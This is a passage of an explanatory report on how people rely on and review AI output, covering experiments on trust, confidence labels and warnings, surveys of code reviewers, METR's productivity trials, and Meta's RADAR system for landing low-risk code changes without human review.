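AI tools sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to this. In their experiment, 577 US adults from the general public watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

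The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams reduced bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected a much larger difference.

The bids also changed less than the tool's record did. A 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25, but the bids fell only from 27 cents to 21. Participants had to write the prompts themselves, so they may have doubted that they would do as well as the examples. But if that doubt had reduced every bid by the same proportion, the bids would have fallen to 15 cents. Some caution was reasonable, since ten diagrams are a short track record. Still, if an office lets engineers form their own impression of a tool, they may use a poor one almost as readily as a good one.

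A lopsided pattern of errors can also make people trust a tool too little. In the diagnostic experiment by von Felten and colleagues, members of the public rejected most of the correct advice from the tool that leaned towards dengue fever, while reliance on the other tool became more appropriate over time. One possible reason is that people stop believing a tool that keeps giving the same answer, even when the answer is right. Engineers could stop believing an AI reviewer that attaches the same security warning to every code change for the same reason.

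### Advisers with an organisation behind them

Many engineering firms will offer staff an assistant that carries the firm's name and answers questions about the firm's standards. Employees may reasonably assume that somebody has checked its answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence on such advisers in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found few direct studies in real settings. Most of their evidence came from related tasks, such as AI-assisted search and quizzes with a chatbot.

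The review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and acting on it, which experiments often conflate. Nearly all the experiments recorded whether people acted on the answer, but few measured doubt or checking directly. The distinction matters for improving a review process because an engineer who rejects a wrong beam size may have recalculated the bending moment, or she may distrust everything the tool produces, in which case she will reject correct sizes too.

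In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, members of the public used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources. In another, people who researched cars with an AI search tool were more satisfied with the experience than those who used ordinary search, even when they made less accurate decisions. High satisfaction with the firm's assistant in a staff survey is therefore poor evidence that people are catching its mistakes.

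No experiment in the review isolates the effect of the organisation's name, but a legal case shows what can happen. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website, and a tribunal held the airline responsible.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help the reader find errors in the tool's reasoning, but it can also simply persuade the reader to accept the answer. According to research that Liu and Gao summarise, explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. Otherwise, they can increase it.

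If the tool explains its answer for the floor beam with "simple supports, 6 metres, 20 kilonewtons per metre, M = wL²/12", an engineer can compare each item with the drawing and look up the formula in a minute. She has nothing to compare if the tool writes only that it considered the loading, followed accepted practice and allowed a suitable margin, though that explanation may still reassure her.

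The experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed fit this account. When people used an AI application to answer factual questions, explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers and ask fewer follow-up questions. They relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or could see inconsistencies.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants with programming backgrounds judged real changes to a Python project with the help of an AI reviewer. One version of the reviewer only recommended accepting or rejecting the change. A second added comments, and a third also highlighted the important lines and explained them.

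Participants trusted the fullest version most, at 3.99 out of 5, but agreed most often with the version that gave comments alone (89 percent of the time). They trusted the bare recommendation least and agreed with it least often. The time they took did not differ by a statistically significant amount between versions. Gao and colleagues suggest that longer explanations may have given participants more to question.

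The main results don't show how many bad recommendations participants caught, so it would be a mistake to pick the second version just because people agreed with it most. The experiment is another example of trust and reliance changing separately.

### Displayed confidence

People may use a confidence label to decide which outputs to check even when the label doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

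In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 20 logic puzzles to 184 adults from the general public. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The "AI" was a script that answered ten of the puzzles correctly. That made it more accurate than most participants, since people in a pilot study had solved only about 26 percent.

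The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. The researchers call these cases calibrated. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and medium on the other five.

| | Helpful label | Misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance, on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

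Misleading confidence labels led participants both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Participants who started with the right answer gave it up more often when the wrong advice was labeled high-confidence. Those who started with a wrong answer usually switched when the right advice was labeled high-confidence, but usually kept their own answer when it was labeled low-confidence.

Every participant saw a single adviser whose labels were helpful on eight puzzles and misleading on seven, so the result does not compare a well-calibrated tool with a badly calibrated one. Across all fifteen puzzles, the labels gave very little information about which answers were right, and participants followed them anyway. The helpful and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, so some of the gap could come from the puzzles themselves, although Fregosi and colleagues chose them to be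 of similar difficulty.

The danger for an engineer is a tool that reports high confidence in nearly every answer. An overconfident model such as GPT-5.6 Sol would label many wrong answers "high" confidence. If an office's records show that a tool's confidence ratings are a poor guide to whether its answers are right, hiding the ratings from reviewers is better.

### Warnings about where a tool fails

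The most common warning is a line under the text box that says the AI can make mistakes. It is very easy to add but seems to have very little effect. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses took its advice about as often whether or not they saw such a warning.

A general warning at best makes people more cautious about every output, so they reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. With a description of where the tool tends to fail, people can decide which outputs to examine. When researchers gave people such descriptions in three kinds of task, the participants got better at detecting errors and relied on the AI more appropriately.

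Suppose, for example, that a tool makes errors in five of 100 beam designs, and four of those five are among the ten designs for balconies. An engineer who has time to check ten designs and picks them at random will look at an average of 0.5 faulty designs. If she knows that the tool often gets balcony designs wrong and checks those ten, she will look at four.

Blanchard and colleagues call specific warnings promising but consider the evidence limited. Most of the experiments they reviewed each used only one kind of content, such as medical advice, so they don't show how much more carefully people check a topic they know to be risky. Specific warnings also go out of date. If a new version of the tool handles balconies well but makes mistakes on stairs, an engineer who follows the old warning will check the wrong ten designs. An office that records errors by type of task can update the warning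 whenever it tests a new version.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An engineer who works out her own answer before reading the tool's will know to check when the two disagree, but if she reads the tool's answer first, she may never think of another. Working out an answer first is an example of what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a measure that makes people think when they might otherwise just accept an answer. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance. The participants were making decisions about nutrition, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about engineers.

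Deciding first doesn't eliminate overreliance. Fregosi and colleagues had every participant commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones. In the hotel review experiment, participants abandoned 28 percent of their correct first answers after seeing wrong advice. Researchers need a first answer to measure reliance, but asking for one is also one of the remedies for overreliance. People who see the AI's answer straight away, as engineers usually do, may therefore overrely on it more than the published rates suggest.

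An engineer who does every calculation in full before opening the tool's version saves no time by using it, but she can commit to a partial answer instead. For the beam, she could write down the span, the load, the type of support and the formula she expects. This takes under a minute and would expose the wrong formula as soon as she opened the page. A programmer can write three or four test cases before reading the code. The test cases record what the programmer expects the code to do and also provide an independent check on it.

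Making a first attempt helps only when the person doing the work knows enough to form a useful opinion. The developers who forgot to check the server's name would have left that check out of their own list too. A specialist's list is likely to help more with that kind of gap.

### Making checks cheaper

Making a check cheaper changes whether it is worth doing, whereas the other remedies try to change what people think of the output. If the tool cites the page and clause behind each number, so that the $150 check in the earlier example takes 12 minutes instead of an hour, the break-even loss falls from about $7,100 to about $1,400.

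Blanchard and colleagues found more reliable improvements from features that make answers easier to verify, such as citations. They suggest that an explanation, by contrast, can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. However, in one experiment on AI-generated misinformation, measures that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

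One explanation may be that a citation helps catch errors only if someone opens it. Some readers will take the presence of a source as proof, and others will open it but miss that it concerns a different grade of steel. The tool can make both mistakes less likely by showing the relevant sentence of the design code beside the number based on it. For software, it can supply a test that the reviewer runs with one command. In either case, the engineer should decide what the check has to cover, because a tool that got the task wrong can produce a test that is easy to run but checks the wrong thing.

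Some aids that work in experiments are hard to get in practice. Highlighting the words a model was least sure of has changed people's behaviour, and so have plain statements that the tool has no data on a question. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that an organisation's adviser would volunteer such a statement.

### Rare errors and real consequences

The errors in these experiments were far more common than a deployed tool's would usually be.

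| Experiment | Participants | Items that contained errors |
|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | Software practitioners | 4 of 4 files |
| Butler and colleagues | Software engineers | 3 of 4 programs |
| Fregosi and colleagues | General public | 10 of 20 answers |
| von Felten and colleagues | General public | Half of the diagnoses |
| Anthis and colleagues | General public | 1, 3 or 5 of 10 diagrams |

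When an AI tool is rarely wrong, researchers have little choice but to show participants errors more often than the tool makes them. If a tool is wrong once in 100 uses, a session with 20 outputs has an 82 percent chance of containing no errors. Showing each participant ten errors would take about 1,000 outputs, which is weeks of work. But a participant who has just seen several mistakes has good reason to look for more, unlike an engineer who has accepted 200 correct designs in a row. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore overestimate the share of errors people catch at work.

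These experiments are also too short to show habits forming. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects. The typical change did not get smaller, so easier work is an unlikely explanation. More approvals don't necessarily mean more mistakes, since reviewers may have learned what the agents do well.

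Participants also had little to lose. Perry and colleagues paid each participant with a $30 gift card, and nobody had to maintain the code or answer for a breach. Some researchers try to create a sense of ownership. In the user study for *HiLDe* (2025), a coding assistant designed to make programmers choose more deliberately among possible outputs, participants were to submit only code they would feel comfortable adding to a public repository. They still risked far less than an engineer who signs a drawing for a building that people will use.

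Real responsibility could make engineers catch more errors than the participants did. Engineers also know their projects and can run tests or ask a colleague, whereas Khojah and colleagues deliberately left tests out. But deadlines and a queue of other work could make engineers catch fewer errors. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, so they are more useful for choosing between ways of presenting an output than for estimating d, the share of errors a reviewer will catch.

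An office can estimate that share for itself by planting known errors in its ordinary work. Someone keeps a list of them and removes any that reviewers miss before the work leaves the office. If reviewers catch 13 of 20, the best estimate of d is 65 percent, though the true share could plausibly be between 41 and 85 percent. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real errors and be rare enough that reviewers don't start expecting them. At one planted error per 100 outputs and 20 outputs per working day, planting 20 errors would take about five months.

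## What engineers say they do, and how far to believe it

Asking reviewers how they review takes a few minutes, compared with months for measuring them with planted errors. Several groups ran such surveys in 2025 and 2026. All of the surveys concern code, so they don't show how engineers check drawings or design calculations.

### More doubt about AI-written changes

The most detailed of these surveys, published by Rahman and colleagues in October 2026, covers 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Canadian research grants paid for part of the work. Nearly half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written code changes. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and by email, using about 3,900 addresses of open-source developers. They received 261 responses in total, so if they wrote to every address, fewer than 7 percent of those people replied. People with strong opinions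 about AI may have been the most likely to answer.

Respondents answered most questions twice, once about changes written by people and once about changes generated mainly by AI. Before reviewing a change in detail, 52.7 percent had high or very high trust in human-written code, but only 15.5 percent had that much in AI-written code. Comparing each person's two answers shows that 64.9 percent trusted AI-written changes less, 24.3 percent trusted both equally, and 10.9 percent trusted AI-written changes more. Asked directly, 61.1 percent said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change.

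They also wanted different evidence. For human-written changes, the most common reason to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41 percent). For AI-written changes, only 23.8 percent gave that reason, and 55.2 percent said they approved once they could reason through all the critical cases themselves.

One question described a common predicament: part of a change is probably fine, but the reviewer can't verify it in the time available.

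| Most typical response | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Block approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| It varies | 5.0% | 5.4% |

The question did not include how serious an error would be, so the answers can't show whether the extra blocking is worthwhile. If the change affects only a script that one team runs once a month, approving it and recording the doubt may be better.

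Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Far more respondents said they relied on their own reasoning to approve AI-written changes than human-written ones, yet fewer said they stepped through difficult logic in their heads (46.2 percent against 56.4 percent). More said they ran or inspected tests, or rewrote part of the AI-written code, so they may reason that way instead. But they reported using about three checking methods on average for both kinds of change.

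### Someone who can vouch for the evidence

Rahman and colleagues explain these answers with an idea they call evidence ownership. A reviewer needs both a passing test and a person who can explain why the test supports the change and answer for it.

Suppose an AI tool writes a date calculation that treats every fourth year as a leap year, and a test that expects 29 February 2100 to exist. The test passes even though 2100 is not a leap year, because it repeats the calculation's mistake. A programmer who had merely forwarded the tool's work could not vouch for the test, even with her name on the change, but she could if she had looked up the calendar rule and chosen the test dates herself.

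The respondents seemed to care about this difference. When AI wrote the change, 29.3 percent of them considered unclear ownership a reason to pause a review, compared with 14.6 percent when a person wrote it. The share who wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" also rose, from 16.3 percent for human-written changes to 33.9 percent for AI-written ones. About as many wanted a named maintainer for human-written changes (13.8 percent) as for AI-written ones (12.6 percent).

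Nobody has shown that such a statement helps reviewers find errors, and a busy programmer can sign one without checking anything. A reviewer can test the kind of statement Rahman and colleagues suggest, in which whoever submits the change says which claims they checked personally, what evidence supports those claims and which questions are still open.

### Which changes they would accept without explanation

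A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reports how likely reviewers said they were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
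| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Both papers report the same 261 responses, 22 exclusions and breakdown by country and experience, so they evidently describe the same 239 people, and this result doesn't independently support the first paper. If that group is unusually sceptical of AI, both papers will overstate how sceptical engineers are. The question about AI-written changes also came second and put more emphasis on human explanation, so the researchers treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

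The kind of change mattered more than who wrote it. Respondents were about 14 times as likely to accept AI-written cleanup as AI-written security code, roughly in line with the expected-loss rule. The gap between human and AI authors was largest for reorganised code, where tests can easily miss a change in behaviour.

It is more worrying that three in five respondents would accept new AI-written tests without an explanation. A bad test does no damage on the day it is added, but the team will use it to approve later changes, so the loss from an error can be much larger than it looks.

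### What counts as a manual review

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, sponsored the survey. In *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…*, Kerner (2026) reports that 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it goes into the program.

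However, engineers who say they "manually review" code may not examine it closely. Fifty-eight percent said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Sixty-eight percent said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny.

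Just 14 percent said their organisation had clear review standards for AI-written code and applied them consistently. Another 42 percent said their organisation applied its guidelines inconsistently, and 42 percent said it let each team decide. Only 22 percent said their organisation tracked defects that escaped review, so most of the others had no obvious way to check whether their reviewers' confidence was justified.

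CodeRabbit benefits if managers believe that human reviewers are struggling. "Very confident" is also a high bar, so the remaining 74 percent may include many people who were fairly confident.

The wording is a bigger problem in a survey by Sonar, which sells software that checks code. Sonar recruited more than 1,100 developers in October 2025, partly from its own user community. Of these, 96 percent did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48 percent always verified it before committing it. Hardly anyone fully trusts code from any source, and a developer who skips the check on a throwaway script can't say she always verifies. The two figures show that distrust doesn't always lead to checking, but not how many developers skipped a check worth doing.

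### Describing one task instead of a habit

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed descriptions of a single recent task, whereas surveys usually ask people what they generally do. In July and August 2025, researchers who write code, nearly all at US universities, described one thing they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided the result was acceptable. Of 527 accounts, 506 had enough detail to analyse.

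| Check described | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

Running code shows that it runs, but gives little evidence about whether a statistical model used the right variable, and scientists often don't know in advance what the right answer looks like. Some respondents tested their code much better than this. One created two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on those first. But another admitted that the more complicated the code became, the less of it they read, and that they just ran it to see what happened.

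The same respondents reported testing and code review much more often when asked about their general habits. About 29 percent said they regularly used unit tests, which are automated tests of small pieces of a program, and 34 percent said they regularly used code review. When they described a single task, automated tests and review by a colleague each came up at most a tenth as often. Some of that gap is to be expected, because a small task such as changing the colours in a chart doesn't need a test suite. O'Brien and colleagues also counted only the checks people mentioned, and they treated "I tested it" as running the code unless the account referred to a set of tests. Even so, an office that wants to know how its engineers check AI output will probably learn more by asking about the last three outputs they accepted than about their usual practice.

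Respondents' confidence that they could judge the output was not reliably related to which checks they described or how many. It was higher among people who had more confidence in the tool (r = 0.33) or in their own ability to do the task alone (r = 0.30). When an engineer signs off confidently, her confidence may therefore reflect her opinion of the tool more than any checks she did.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

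The best-known comparison of developers' beliefs with what happened comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use.

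When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, although they could work without AI. Tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The recorded time included any revisions that project reviewers asked for.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results work out as follows.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
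| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were 19 percent slower with AI and still believed at the end that it had made them 20 percent faster.

The developers in the trial logged how long each task took, but they couldn't tell how long the same task would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse, because nobody does it twice. A reviewer who says she examines AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones is making a similar comparison, usually with no log at all. Misjudging speed doesn't prove that people also misjudge how carefully they check, but the errors they miss are even harder to notice than lost minutes.

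The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers also knew their code unusually well and worked on projects with high standards, which left less room for a tool to help. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models.

### Why the old slowdown is out of date

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI made the returning developers 18 percent faster, with an interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. It estimated that the new developers were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have sped up either group.

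METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took.

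Withholding tasks from a study can hide a large benefit from AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25 hours out of 100. If she keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the results will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 were probably getting more help from AI than those in the first trial.

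The 19 percent slowdown was measured in a few experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, so it is a poor basis for predicting how much time an engineer will save or lose with an agent that can finish a day's work alone. The gap between the developers' own estimates and the measured results is harder to dismiss. Some developers in the second experiment reported very large speedups, but METR still warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

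### What review records show

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that public projects on GitHub accepted changes by AI agents several times faster than human-written ones, with less discussion per line. If reviewers demanded more evidence from AI-written changes, those changes would presumably take longer to approve. In 40.1 percent of cases, the only person who examined the agent's change was the developer who had asked for it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5 percent.

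Oversight improved over time by one measure. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written changes. Most survey respondents described treating agent-written changes more strictly, but by this measure projects treated the two alike. The improvement also seems to conflict with *Habituation at the Gate*, which found that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they gain experience with agents. Both could be true if new reviewers joined while experienced ones relaxed.

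The records are also open to interpretation. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones, depending on whether the developer who instructed the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. A developer who reads an agent's work closely is doing a real review, but she also wrote the request, so she may overlook whatever the request left out.

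Company data is less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt AI helped them, while activity logs from the analytics firm Faros AI showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing their changes. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a later Faros report in which changes accepted without any review were up 31.3 percent. Faros sells products to the teams it measures, as Osmani points out, and its customers may differ from open-source projects.

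### Why stated doubt may not show up in experiments

Most of the 239 practitioners said they trusted AI-written changes less, but an "AI" label made no detectable difference in experiments with 385 developers and with 447 engineers at Microsoft.

The questionnaire may have exaggerated the difference. Each question about human-written changes was followed on the same page by the same question about AI-written ones, and respondents knew that the study compared the two. Saying they are careful with AI also makes engineers look responsible. But more than a third of respondents reported equal or higher trust in AI-written changes, and half gave the same main reason for approving both kinds, so they weren't all giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

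Respondents may also have been thinking of different code from that used in the experiments. The experiments change only the label, whereas at work an AI-written change may be larger than usual or come from someone who can't explain it. When 158 respondents described why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 64 mentioned missing project context and 42 mentioned size or volume. A reviewer who reacts to those problems would reasonably be sceptical at work but unmoved by a label on a short, tidy piece of code. This explanation seems the most plausible because it allows both the survey and the experiments to be right.

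Alternatively, reviewers may feel more doubt but not catch more errors as a result. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, people looked longer at passages with an AI label but apparently read them no more thoroughly.

The experiments could instead understate how often reviewers act on their doubts at work, where a reviewer who will be called at night if a change fails has more reason to do so.

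To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask people what they do and then measure what the same people do. Rahman and colleagues suggest experiments that record how many defects reviewers find and vary the order of human-written and AI-written changes between participants. An office that already plants errors can do a simpler version by first asking its reviewers what share of errors they catch. If they say 90 percent but catch 65 percent of the planted errors, a tool that is wrong 3 percent of the time will leave errors in about 1 percent of the reviewed outputs, rather than the 0.3 percent the reviewers would expect.

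## Records from deployed systems: code review at Meta and rover driving at JPL

Meta now lets some code changes into its products without any person reading them. When an AI model planned two drives for a rover on Mars in December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reviewed both plans and ran the commands through a simulator before sending them. Both approaches make sense given how many outputs there were, how much work each check took and whether anyone could undo a mistake.

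### Why Meta stopped reading every change

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that decides which code changes can land, or enter the company's shared code, without human review. Meta built it because AI tools were producing code faster than people could read it. Within a year, the number of significant lines in each change that a person landed rose by 105.9 percent. The number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of that increase to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, the average developer was producing about three times as much code as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1).

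Reviewers couldn't keep up. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the backlog means that each hour of review holds up more other work. For example, a reviewer who spends an hour on the removal of unused code may be delaying a security fix.

### From the source of a change to its tests

RADAR first sorts changes by source. The sources include people, codemods and an AI agent called RACER. Codemods are programs that make one kind of edit across many files, sometimes with a language model writing each edit. RACER works from runbooks, each a stored prompt for one type of job, such as removing unused code. At the time of the study, RACER landed about 3,000 changes a week, 59 percent of them without revisions by a person.

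If a codemod doesn't use a language model, its edits are predictable enough that reviewers can approve the program once, just as an engineer can check one template instead of 200 steel connections. RADAR then lets the program's changes through without a risk score or an AI review.

Next, RADAR won't land changes to open-source code, to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or to code that needs additional reviews under Meta's own rules. For changes by people, it also blocks particular files and phrases. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. It also permanently bars any runbook with a word such as "test" in its name, so that no AI agent alters the testing system unsupervised. Oddly, the AI reviewer at a later gate classifies added tests as safe.

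Each remaining change gets a risk score for how likely it is to cause a failure in a live product. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) explains that some teams used to freeze their code during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping season. With the score, they could let the safer changes through. During one event in 2024, developers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with what Meta calls minimal impact on its products.

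The score comes from a version of Meta's Llama language model that engineers trained on past code changes, each labelled 0 or 1 for risk. The model predicts the label for each new change, and the probability it gives to "1" is the score. RADAR then ranks the change against others and applies a threshold that depends on the source.

| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | Main condition besides the score |
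|---|---|---|
| Codemod without a language model | None | Reviewers have approved the program |
| Unproven AI source | Safest 20% | AI review of every change |
| Proven runbook | Safest 50% | A strong safety record and a daily limit |
| Person | Safest 5% | An eligible author, with a role in handling live problems |

Meta is ten times stricter with people than with a proven AI runbook. This is likely because a runbook repeats one narrow job, so its past changes are good evidence about the next one, whereas a programmer may do something new every day.

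The thresholds are based on how changes rank by risk, not on their probability of causing an incident. If changes in general became twice as likely to cause an incident, a threshold that admits the safest half would still admit half, unless Meta compares new changes with a fixed set of old ones. The score also predicts how likely an incident is but not how much damage it would do, so it helps estimate 1 − q in the expected-loss rule but not L. The excluded areas partly make up for this, because they keep RADAR away from code where an error could be especially damaging.

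Changes that meet the threshold go to an AI reviewer, a language model that sorts each edit into a category. Safe categories include formatting, documentation, extra logging and removing unused code. A single sign of risk, such as a suspected bug, a security flaw or high complexity, sends the change to a person. The model must also give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10, but Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes that scored 8 turned out to be faulty. In the Django experiment, AI reviewers accepted nearly half or more of the wrong changes, so it is reassuring that this reviewer usually sees only changes that have already passed the other gates.

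Finally, a change must pass automated checks such as builds and tests. For changes by people, RADAR looks at these results before it calls the AI reviewer. Meta is also trying to improve its tests. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes using language models to create tests for a change just before it lands.

When a bot's change passes all the gates, it lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If that change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it, though the author can still ask for a review.

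Organisations within Meta can adjust these settings. One loosened its threshold for bots so much that the risk score effectively stopped filtering them, leaving most of the screening to the AI reviewer. The usual thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how cautious any particular team is.

### Earning a looser threshold

To land changes without review, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and landed enough changes to give a meaningful record. Over the same period, people must have rejected few of its changes, and engineers must have reverted, or undone, few of those that landed. Meta raises the threshold from the safest 20 percent to the safest 50 percent for runbooks it has put on an approved list because of their strong safety records.

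The strength of a 60-day record depends on how many changes the runbook made in that time. By the rule of three, a clean record at 10 changes a day (600 in total) would rule out an incident rate above about one in 200. At 2,000 a day, it would rule out a rate above about one in 40,000. Both figures assume that the changes fail independently, which is doubtful when they all come from one prompt. A fault that takes three months to cause trouble wouldn't appear in the record.

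Meta sets a daily limit for each runbook, from 10 to 2,000 changes, which reduces the damage if the runbook's record turns out to be misleading. If a runbook starts making a harmful edit and nobody notices for three days, up to 30 bad changes would land at the lowest limit and up to 6,000 at the highest. Meta gives high limits only to runbooks with established records, and it can pause a runbook after an incident.

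RADAR judges each runbook separately, even when two make identical edits. If one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks it and lets the other continue. This can look unfair to the blocked runbook's owner, but it means no one has to decide in advance which differences between prompts matter.

### What happened to half a million changes

The results cover 535,290 changes, and RADAR reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day.

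| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by RADAR | 535,290 |
| Changes landed by RADAR | 331,720 (62%) |
| Revert rate | One third of the rate for other changes |
| Production incident rate | One fiftieth of the rate for other changes |

Adams and colleagues calculated the incident and revert rates from all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't land. A change that never lands can't cause an incident. If none of the 203,570 changes that RADAR didn't land ever landed, and the comparison group contains only landed changes, the incident rate per landed change would be about one thirty-first of the comparison group's, and the revert rate just over half. The true ratios are probably between these and the published ones, because people will have approved some of the changes that RADAR turned down.

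The paper reports no absolute rates, so engineers outside Meta can't tell how many incidents these changes caused or use Meta's results in the expected-loss rule.

### Why the low incident rate doesn't prove that skipping review is safe

RADAR picks the changes that are least likely to fail, so they should cause fewer incidents than other changes, whoever reviews them. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10 percent of changes with the highest risk scores may include 60 percent of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the riskiest 1,000 would then include 60 of them, and the other 9,000 would include 40.

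| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| All others | 9,000 | 40 | 0.44% |

The rate is 13.5 times lower in the second group, even if the same people review both groups in the same way. RADAR is more selective than this, since it usually takes only the safest 5 to 50 percent and then removes more at its other gates. Selection could therefore account for much, and perhaps all, of the fiftyfold difference.

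Meta could better measure the effect of human review by sending a random half of the changes that pass every gate to a human reviewer and comparing incident rates between the two halves. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random, but still conclude that automation can reduce the backlog "without compromising production safety", which is more than their comparison can establish.

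According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, although the wording is ambiguous. If a reviewer would indeed have caught none, skipping the review did no harm in those cases. But Meta was judging the failures of its own system, and it is hard to know afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

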